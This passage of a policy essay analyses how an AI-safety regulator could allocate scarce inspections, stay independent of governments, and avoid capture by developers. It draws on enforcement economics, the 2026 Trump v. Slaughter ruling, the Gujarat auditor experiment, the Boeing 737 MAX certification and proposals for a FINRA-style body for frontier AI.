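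Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students playing for money. In the version closest to Harrington's idea, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the close group was only 150. The model predicted that everybody would comply in the close group and nobody in the light one. The actual rates were 63% and 11%, so the effect was present but weaker than predicted. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on companies being identical and on the regulator knowing what compliance costs them. Frontier developers differ widely, and they know these costs far better than the regulator does.

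The best evidence from practice comes from American air-pollution law, where the EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators". A working paper by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), covering more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013, shows how differently high priority violators were treated from other plants.

| Status of the plant | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
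|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

A plant could lose the top status only by resolving all its violations, which often required an expensive investment. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated how much plants disliked fines, inspections, the status itself and the cost of investing, then simulated what would happen if the EPA fined all violators alike. In the published version, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), pollution damage rises by 164% if total fines stay the same. To keep the damage constant, regulators would have to impose 519% more in fines, or about six times as much.

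Escalation also saves staff time. When the working paper simulated removing escalation while holding total fines constant, the share of high priority violators rose from 1.3% to about 30%, and regulators had to carry out more than twice as many inspections. Escalating more steeply than the EPA did would have helped little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced the damage by only about 3%.

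The EPA never tried the alternative, so these figures come from a model of how plants respond, and some of them are imprecise. The plants also had years to violate the rules, pay fines and improve. An AI-safety regulator should therefore borrow only the tougher treatment of violators. It can add inspections and raise fines for a developer that has broken the rules, and require it to fix the cause before the extra scrutiny ends. It shouldn't free up resources for this by neglecting developers with clean records, whose new models each still need a basic examination.

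### Where deterrence fails

The deterrence condition compares the fine with the developer's gain and leaves out the harm to the public. In the example, even the best list leaves three developers free to cut corners. Five compliant companies out of eight is a good result when a violation means some extra air pollution, but when a violation could cause a catastrophe, the other three matter more.

Concentrating inspections is therefore a way to cope with a shortage of them. With a third inspection each quarter, the regulator could pick at random from all eight developers, and the expected fine of 0.375 × 3 = 1.125 would make them all comply. A fine just above 4 would do the same with two inspections. Lando and Shavell similarly argue that concentrating inspectors has no advantage if a regulator can hire more at a constant cost. Training people to test frontier models takes time, so there is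 a real shortage in the short run, but a legislature shouldn't treat a well-designed list as a permanent substitute for a third team.

Fines also have limits. The AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover for providers of general-purpose models is €1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion. If the developer expects an inspection half the time, the fine deters only shortcuts worth less than €600 million, and beating a rival to market may be worth more. Heyes reports evidence that some American companies put their most dangerous activities into subsidiaries with few assets, leaving courts little to take. When a harm would exceed what a developer could pay, the regulator has to rely on its power to act before release.

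Companies that a government depends on pose a different problem. Suppose one of the eight developers supplies the armed forces, and everyone believes that officials would punish it only one time in five. Even if the regulator inspected it every quarter, the expected fine would be 1 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the company would still cut corners. Selecting it for inspection more often can't solve this, because the problem is that officials are unlikely to punish it.

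Officials may be tempted to strike a deal with such a company. Heyes and Rickman (1999) argue in *Regulatory dealing* that regulators sometimes tolerate a violation in one area in return for compliance in another. In an example from Heyes's survey, complying costs a company 15 in each of two areas, and the maximum fine is 10 in each. If the regulator punishes every violation, the company prefers to pay 20 in fines rather than 30 to comply. If the regulator offers to ignore one area in return for compliance in the other, the company prefers to pay 15 to comply there, and the regulator gets half of what it wanted instead of nothing. Such a deal is defensible if the ignored violation is a late report. It would be dangerous if the developer promised better protection against theft in return for weaker tests for biological-weapons risks, since an attacker needs only one weakness.

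Inspections also miss violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a flaw in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular flaw is 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69, over three yearly audits, so nearly a third of such flaws go undetected. In the example of the eight developers, the list of four still works if inspectors find 80% of violations, because the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2, but it fails if they find only 60%, because the expected fine falls to 0.9.

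Companies can lower this figure on purpose. Heyes describes factories that might build clean dummy sections to distract inspectors, and a developer could keep its riskiest experiments out of the records it shows them. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage companies to hide things, while more thorough ones encourage them to be open. This favours a few deep inspections over many shallow ones, even though the regulator must then be more selective about its targets.

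### Reducing the conflict

Legislators can't remove the competition for staff, but they can make it less harmful, for example by fixing the triggers for action in advance. The law could require that an unanswered information request become a formal case after ten working days, or that a model which crosses a published danger threshold get a deep inspection before release. Officials then spend less time choosing targets, and a developer can't easily complain that they singled it out. Sanctions also become more credible because starting a case doesn't depend on an official's courage. But developers will learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so the regulator also needs the freedom to add targets if it gives written reasons.

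Several triggers may go off at once, so the regulator should announce the order in which it will take the cases. Suppose all eight developers miss a deadline and the regulator can pursue only one. If it chooses at random, each faces a one-in-eight chance of a case and may decide to wait. If it publishes an order, the first developer knows it will face a case unless it answers, so it answers. The second is then first in line, and so on. Chassang and colleagues find this arrangement fairer than it looks, because it treats all the companies that comply alike and differentiates only among those that refuse.

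*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) tested a version of the method on 13,432 people in Lima who were late with their property tax. The city could seize money from only about 400 of them a month. For a randomly chosen group, it threatened a few hundred people at a time, set a clear deadline and moved on to others as people paid. Over five months, it collected 9.2% more from this group than from the group it treated as usual, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few very large payments. It made almost the same number of seizures in both groups, 533 and 531.

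The method has two limits for an AI-safety regulator. First, the city knew exactly who hadn't paid, but a regulator knows only who hasn't filed a report, not who has cheated on a safety test. Second, a company that refuses to give in delays action against the companies after it. Under Chassang and colleagues' formula, if one company in four will fight whatever happens, two case teams can keep roughly the first eight companies compliant. If half will fight, they can keep only the first four compliant.

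Separate teams for inspections and cases would stop a lawsuit from taking inspectors away, but would leave fewer inspectors when there is no case. Suppose the regulator in the example gets its third team. If all three inspect and one switches to casework when necessary, all eight developers comply when there is no case, and a list of five still works during one. If the third team handles only cases, the list never grows beyond five. The shared pool looks better, unless the fear of losing inspectors makes the regulator reluctant to open cases. By the formula for the length of the list, separation is worthwhile only if this reluctance would let more than about four in ten violators escape. The loss of inspectors is smaller in practice because a case needs mostly lawyers, while an inspection needs people who can test models. The regulator should therefore keep a separate team of lawyers for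 cases and let a few testers move between inspections and casework.

Short, reversible holds let a regulator act on thin evidence. Under the stopping rule, a hold of a few days can be justified even when the regulator is far from certain, and the regulator can use that time to collect the evidence needed for a longer measure. A hold also deters because it takes effect immediately. The review *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* lists speed, likelihood and severity as the three elements of deterrence.

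Suppose again that a fine follows only half the time, but that the regulator holds a release whenever an inspection finds a violation, which costs the developer 1. The expected cost for a developer on the list of four is then 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 + 1) = 1.25, so it complies even though the fine is uncertain. But testers have to work on the model while the release waits, so a regulator that imposes three holds at once may use up most of the time it has gained.

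Random checks keep unlisted developers from feeling safe. In the example, the regulator can make one every three quarters. The four listed developers would still face a 5/12 chance of inspection each quarter, and 5/12 × 3 = 1.25 is enough to make them comply. Such occasional checks won't deter the other four by themselves, but they can find a violator that the regulator had no reason to suspect, which then moves onto the list. They can also show, as in the Gujarat and workplace studies, whether the regulator's own choices are better than chance. The law should explicitly authorise random checks. Shimshack and Ward note that the American rule on neutral selection also prohibited purely random inspections, and a developer could use a similar rule to challenge them.

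## How independent can it be of government?

Political independence should prevent a regulator from leaving a dangerous model alone because a minister wants it on the market, or from pursuing a harmless model because the developer has angered the president. Either can happen even when the regulator has good evidence and enough staff.

### The parts of political independence

Political independence has four parts, and a regulator can have some without the others. The rules on appointment and dismissal determine whether its head can refuse a minister's request and keep the job. The budget matters because a government can weaken a regulator without dismissing anyone, by refusing it staff. Instructions from ministers are harmless when they set policy, such as telling the regulator to look at biological risks first, but dangerous when they decide a case, such as telling it to drop an investigation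 of a particular developer. Finally, the right to publish lets the regulator tell the public about findings that a minister would rather keep quiet.

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, which is a political executive. CAISI and UK AISI are units of ministries. Until June 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, was the standard example of an agency with protected leadership.

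| | AI Office | CAISI and UK AISI | FTC until June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The Commission appoints and can move the head | The ministry appoints and can move the head | The president appointed commissioners for seven years, with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss them only for specific faults |
| Budget | Part of the Commission's budget | Part of the ministry's budget | Set by Congress |
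| Single cases | The Commission takes the formal decisions | The minister can give instructions | The commissioners voted |
| Publication | The Commission decides | The ministry can hold a report back | The commissioners decided |

Units within ministries have the least protection from the government of the day. In 2025 the British and American governments each renamed their AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on national security, and neither needed a vote in the legislature to do so.

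The European treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but the AI Office has no such protection from the commissioners themselves. Its budget is also a weakness, because a shortage of staff can prevent a case as effectively as an order from a commissioner. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports an estimate that supervising the most powerful models would take more than 150 people, over four times as many as did that work when enforcement began. It also reports that rigid EU salaries slow down recruitment.

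Outside experts provide some balance. The Office has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can ignore the alert, but it can't later deny that it was warned.

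### Why would a government give up control?

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the best-known answer in the 1990s. A government can't credibly promise not to interfere, because its interests change after it makes the promise and the next majority can undo its decisions. It can make the promise believable by giving the decision to someone else.

The stopping rule shows how strong the temptation can be. In the earlier example, a month's hold was justified when the chance of a serious flaw exceeded 2%. Suppose a minister faces an election in three months. Voters will blame the minister for the whole delay but for only a fifth of the loss, because the harm would probably come later, under a successor. The minister's threshold is then five times as high, or 10%. If testers put the chance at 5%, the minister will want to release the model, even after sincerely promising last year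 to stop such models.

Dutch politicians have changed their minds in much this way. In late 2005 the lower house of parliament called for a large cut in the burden of supervision, which led to budget cuts at inspectorates such as the food safety authority. After the financial crisis, the same house rebuked the central bank and the financial markets authority for supervising the banks too weakly. Jan Schinkelshoek tells this story in a collection of essays on independent supervision, Braun, Heringa and Schinkelshoek (2021), *Lijdelijk toezien?*

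Fabrizio Gilardi, another political scientist, tested Majone's idea by measuring how much independence the law gives regulators. In a 2005 comparison of 17 countries and seven sectors, he scored each regulator on criteria such as its head's term of office, its finances and its relations with the government. Regulators of electricity, telecoms and other markets tended to score higher than those for food safety, medicines or the environment. This fits Majone's argument, because a company that builds a power station needs a promise that will last for decades. But the scores measure only legal independence, which a government may not respect in practice.

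An AI-safety regulator is closest in subject to food and medicines regulators, over which governments have kept more control. But it has the same credibility problem as the electricity regulator. The public needs to believe that it will stop a popular model, and developers need to believe that it won't stop one for political reasons.

However, independence makes a regulator less accountable to voters. If unelected officials take away a model that millions of people use, voters can't remove those officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court argues that when officials answer to a president, the people know whom to blame and whom to fire. The Court adds that an agency shielded from the president often becomes more dependent on Congress, so it is no freer of politics than before.

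Defenders of independence reply that parliament and the courts can hold a regulator to account. Parliament writes the law, questions the regulator's head and can change the rules, and courts can overturn unlawful decisions. Henk den Uijl and Paul Frissen, in the essays edited by Braun and colleagues, go further and argue that supervision is one of the checks and balances that limit political power. In their view, an inspectorate that merely carries out policy has lost much of its purpose.

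Courts are a stronger check on what a regulator does than on what it fails to do. A developer whose model is put on hold will quickly go to court, but people who will be harmed by a model the regulator allowed don't yet know it, so they can't challenge the decision. Parliament therefore has to review decisions not to act as well.

Politicians should also decide how much delay a country should accept to avoid a given harm, because this part of the stopping rule is a question of values. A government can settle it openly, in advance and for all developers, and leave the regulator to apply the answer to each model. The rule also depends on the chance that a model has a serious flaw, which is a question of fact that testers are the best people to answer.

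### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a ruling that had protected FTC commissioners since 1935.

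On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president and be dismissible at will. The FTC exercised that power by writing binding rules, by investigating companies and deciding cases against them itself, and by suing them in court. A federal AI regulator would have to do at least one of these things to be more than an adviser, so Congress probably can't protect its leaders from dismissal.

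The opinion leaves room for a body that only investigates and informs. Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and the Supreme Court contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore try to set up its own institute, with a protected head, to test models and report its findings. The commerce secretary would still decide whether to stop a release, but could not suppress the report. The institute might have trouble getting the models, however. The Court says that an agency exercises executive power when it executes a mandate from Congress against private parties, and forcing a developer to hand over a model could well count as doing so. The institute might have to rely on developers' consent or on Congress's own subpoenas.

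The central bank is the other exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom the president had tried to dismiss. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's distinct historical tradition. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. Neither reading helps an AI regulator much, since it would have no tradition like the Federal Reserve's, which goes back to the First Bank of the United States.

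The Court didn't say whether the president can directly dismiss lower-level officials, whom agency heads appoint. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was exceptionally broad and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Those employees would include the testers who write an AI regulator's findings.

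The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has. Congress can require the Senate's consent to appointments, a minimum number of members before a commission may act, a supermajority for decisions, and procedures that every agency must follow. The Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act, which is a serious problem when a release is days away. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, a developer may deploy its model if the review misses its deadline. If the reviews were done by a commission that needed a minimum number of members to act, a president could let a model through by dismissing enough commissioners to leave too few.

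Congress could favour caution by requiring a supermajority to end a hold early. In a commission of five, for example, any two members could impose a three-day hold, but ending it early would take four. A president could still dismiss members who refused to end it, but would have to do so publicly and before the three days ran out.

The ruling doesn't cover state officials. Voters in California and New York elect their attorneys general, so neither the president nor the governor can simply dismiss the person who enforces the state's AI law. Election gives these officials their own source of authority, though it doesn't take them out of politics.

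### Tariffs and the AI Office

A foreign government can also pressure a regulator. On 24 July 2026, the day after the Commission fined Google, President Trump threatened the EU with a trade investigation and a "substantial" tariff. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed", as Mason reports in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers nine days later.

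The threat was part of a longer dispute over European digital regulation. In February, President Macron of France had said that the United States would certainly attack Europe over the issue in the coming months, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). In September, the US Justice Department applied to support the social media company X in its challenge to a €120 million European fine. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court (Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the American administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on its commercial interests.

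In November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on European goods, or 20% if it judged consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The official reason was excess manufacturing capacity, not digital fines, as The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains. But Washington could threaten to impose the higher rate in any dispute.

Americans buy roughly €500 billion of European goods a year, so raising the tariff from 15% to 20% could add as much as €25 billion a year in duties, compared with a maximum AI Act fine of €1.2 billion in the earlier example. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU and also decides on the fine, so it has both a reason and the power to drop a case.

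A separate agency would be less exposed to tariff threats from Washington, because a threat works best against somebody who can grant the demand. An agency with no say over tariffs gains nothing by dropping a case to lower them. Washington could still press the Commission to change the law or cut the agency's budget, but both take longer than dropping a case and are harder to hide.

A month after the threats, the AI Office still sent its first information requests, including to American developers. That is only weak evidence of resolve, because a request puts little burden on the company. The Office's independence will be tested harder when it first proposes to fine an American developer or withdraw its model from the market. If the Commission then closes the case, outsiders won't know whether it lacked evidence or feared a tariff, unless it has to publish its reasons.

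### The state as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and what they want as customers may conflict with what a safety regulator wants. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar its contractors as well as its own staff from using Anthropic's products (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

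On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, finding it invalid under the law the government had used and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so the Pentagon had reason to fear that a defence system might fail when needed. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into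 its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation that the court upheld remains in force in the meantime.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument as a buyer. An army can't rely on software that may refuse an order, and no law obliges it to accept a supplier's terms. But besides ending a purchase, the designation affects what other companies may use in their work for the Pentagon. The court's reasoning is also broad, because it relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could update it, which is true of every developer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against any domestic supplier whose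 restrictions conflict with its needs.

This matters to a safety regulator because training a model to refuse certain tasks is one of the main safeguards it might require. Suppose that, in the earlier example of eight developers, a developer that keeps a safeguard also loses government contracts worth 3 units. Its gain from dropping the safeguard rises from 1 to 4, which is more than the fine of 3, so the fine no longer deters it, even if it is sure to be fined.

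The dispute also makes voluntary testing harder. A developer that is fighting one department in court may hesitate to give another department a model without safeguards. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, the developer's dispute with the Pentagon was already under way. The two matters may be unrelated, but the Commerce Department can't easily prove that, because it answers to the same president as the Pentagon.

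Legislators could reduce the conflict by barring the government from excluding a supplier because of a safeguard that the regulator requires. If the armed forces need a version without the safeguard, they could apply to the regulator for an exemption and give their reasons. They would then be one party among others and would no longer settle the question through a contract.

### The Dutch bill on inspectorates

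Most governments will keep their AI regulator inside a ministry, at least at first. The Dutch government's draft *Kaderwet rijksinspecties* (framework act on government inspectorates) covers eleven inspectorates inside ministries.

Since 2016 the Dutch have had rules on how ministers should treat their inspectorates, but these are only a promise of self-restraint with no legal force. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidskompasformulier voor internetconsultatie*, a form that explains the bill, concludes from several recent cases of improper influence that the promise was not enough. In it, the government admits that it has Majone's problem.

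The public consultation version of the bill would limit the instructions a minister may give inspectorates, both in general and on single cases, but wouldn't abolish them. Inspectorates could publish their findings without going through the minister. The bill would also give them more financial autonomy and protect their work programmes against interference. An inspectorate could have a board, which the ministry expects to be less vulnerable to outside pressure than a single head. Independent reviewers would assess each inspectorate at least every five years.

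The ministry considered moving the inspectorates out of the ministries but rejected the idea because it wants ministers to remain answerable to parliament and inspectors' findings to feed directly into policy. Inspectorates therefore still couldn't inform parliament on their own initiative, and the ministry accepts that some tension between independence and ministerial responsibility will always remain.

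### Safeguards that don't require separation

Several of these safeguards would suit the AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI in their current form. The most useful is a rule that any instruction on a single case must be in writing, give reasons and be made public, after a short delay if it must first be secret. A minister could still overrule the regulator, but voters would know who had done it. This meets the democratic objection and fits the Supreme Court's argument that people should know whom to blame.

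The regulator also needs its own right to publish its technical findings, or at least to deliver them to a parliamentary committee by a fixed date. The Dutch bill does not provide for this reporting to parliament, but an AI regulator should have it because so much of its evidence will be confidential. In the United States, a duty to report has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, although a rule written for a single regulator would be less certain to survive.

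Legislators could fund the regulator for several years at a time and set a minimum number of technical staff in law. The Commission could separate the officials who negotiate tariffs from those who handle AI cases, and record any contact between them. It could do this now, without changing the AI Act.

Protection against dismissal is the safeguard that is hardest for a regulator inside a ministry to replace. A fixed term helps where the constitution allows it, as in most of Europe. In the United States, a president willing to take the blame can dismiss the head of any federal AI regulator that enforces the law. This is one reason some Americans would rather give the task to an industry-run body, although that body would instead have to prove its independence from the companies.

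## How independent can it be of the companies?

A regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it supervises, without anyone taking a bribe. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can use it to their advantage. A captured AI regulator might be lenient on the tests that developers expect to fail. It might also write rules so expensive to follow that only the largest developers could comply. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

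### Routes to capture

The most obvious way for companies to influence a regulator is through its funding. If ten developers each pay a tenth of its budget and can stop whenever they like, one angry developer can force it to cut a tenth of its staff.

Hiring is a less visible way for companies to influence a regulator. Suppose a government tester earns $200,000 a year and could earn $1 million at a developer. If a harsh report lowers the tester's chance of getting a three-year job there by ten percentage points, writing it has an expected cost of 0.1 × 3 × $800,000 = $240,000, more than a year's salary. Few testers would do this calculation, but some may choose milder words. People who move from a developer to the regulator may bring their old employer's view of which dangers are real.

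The regulator also depends on evidence that the developer selects. Suppose a dangerous ability shows up in 60% of test runs. If the developer runs the test five times and accurately reports only the most reassuring run, the report will reveal the ability only when all five runs show it, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The regulator can prevent this by asking for the test plan in advance and for the logs of every run.

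Finally, the developer may decide who gets to see the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). That is much better than access for one release, but the promise is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

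### What changed when companies no longer chose their auditors

The strongest evidence on these incentives comes from Gujarat, where large polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who also ran the Gujarat inspection experiment, tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

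The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, picked at random, kept the normal system. For the others, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then remeasured emissions at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass off an illegal reading as a legal one. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

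The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile. The effect is modest, but the experimenters achieved it without changing the pollution limits or the fines.

An AI developer that hires its own evaluator recreates Gujarat's normal system. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a developer, and an honest but damaging report would lower the evaluator's chance of getting the next contract from 90% to 40%. Reporting honestly would then cost the evaluator an expected $2.5 million. That cost disappears if someone else assigns the evaluators and pays them a fixed fee.

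Copying the system would be harder in AI because two good teams can test the same model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas a second engineer can check the first one's work by measuring the same chimney. An evaluator should therefore lose pay or its accreditation for hiding failed runs or reporting results that its logs don't support, but not for reaching an unusual conclusion. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of evaluators. If only five are qualified and two do consulting work for the developer, the regulator can draw from just three. Because the experimenters changed several things at once, nobody can be sure that random assignment would work without the repeat measurements.

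Gujarat's plants also knew that the regulator could use an honest report to punish them. Better evaluators would probably change developers' behaviour less if no authority could act on their findings.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a company's employees do the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them.

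Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process before two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House committee's report on the approval, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

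The FAA also lost track of the design as Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key engineers responsible for certification did not, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly. The agency could legally have taken the work back from Boeing, but it had no reason to because it believed the system was minor.

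Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. Congress kept the practice when it reformed the law in 2020, but it gave the FAA approval over the people manufacturers select and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

For AI, the case suggests dividing the work by how well people understand it. A developer could run routine tests for known abilities, subject to spot checks, while the regulator or an assigned evaluator tests anything new. The developer should also have to report every important change made after a test, such as giving the model new tools or letting it reason for longer, because otherwise the regulator may approve a weaker system than the one that reaches the public.

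### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model in the AI debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms must join. It writes rules for them, examines them and punishes violations, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

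*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how quickly the idea spread. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed such a body in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in a June white paper and called it a "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay with a similar plan.

Hassabis wants the government to oversee the body, industry to fund it, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers to staff it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Under Google's proposal, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at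 first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process was shown to work. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the body could slow the industry if needed.

Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this type (republished in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would report to the SEC. The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

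The draft order stalled in August, and no such order had been issued by early December. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

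Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody has said how it would enforce them. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers would probably not take part at first.

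The planned authority would be a self-regulatory organisation only in a loose sense. FINRA can discipline a brokerage because the firm can't do business without belonging to it, and the SEC can step in if FINRA is too lenient with its members. With the planned authority, membership would be optional and no government regulator would oversee it. It would also certify the auditors who check its founders.

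| Plan | Who makes the rules | Who can overrule them | Who pays | Must developers take part? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Hassabis | A standards body with independent experts | The government | Mostly industry | Not at first, later yes | Proposed |
| Draft linked to Bessent | An independent regulator, with industry input | The SEC | Unpublished | Unpublished | Stalled |
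| Thomas | A board with an independent majority | A supervisor built from part of CAISI | Customers of computing providers, through a levy | Yes | Proposed |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body founded by three developers | Nobody in government | Unpublished | No | Launch planned by early 2027 |
| White House accord | Each company | Nobody | Each company | No | Signed, first deadlines on 31 December |

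### Thomas's design

Thomas explains in the most detail how such a body could resist capture. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervisor would set this threshold, because members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The developers would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had a seat of its own. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas sees this as the best protection against politics after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president could dismiss the supervisor's leaders but not the governors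 of a private non-profit. The president would still have some influence through the supervisor, which would approve the body's rules and budget.

On a board like FINRA's, the independent governors have a majority of only two. The industry governors can win a vote by persuading two of the 12 independent ones, so the board's independence depends heavily on who those 12 are. Thomas proposes that a mostly independent committee nominate candidates, who would then need majorities of both the industry governors and the independent governors. The supervisor could veto the winner. Thomas argues that this would produce independent governors whom industry respects.

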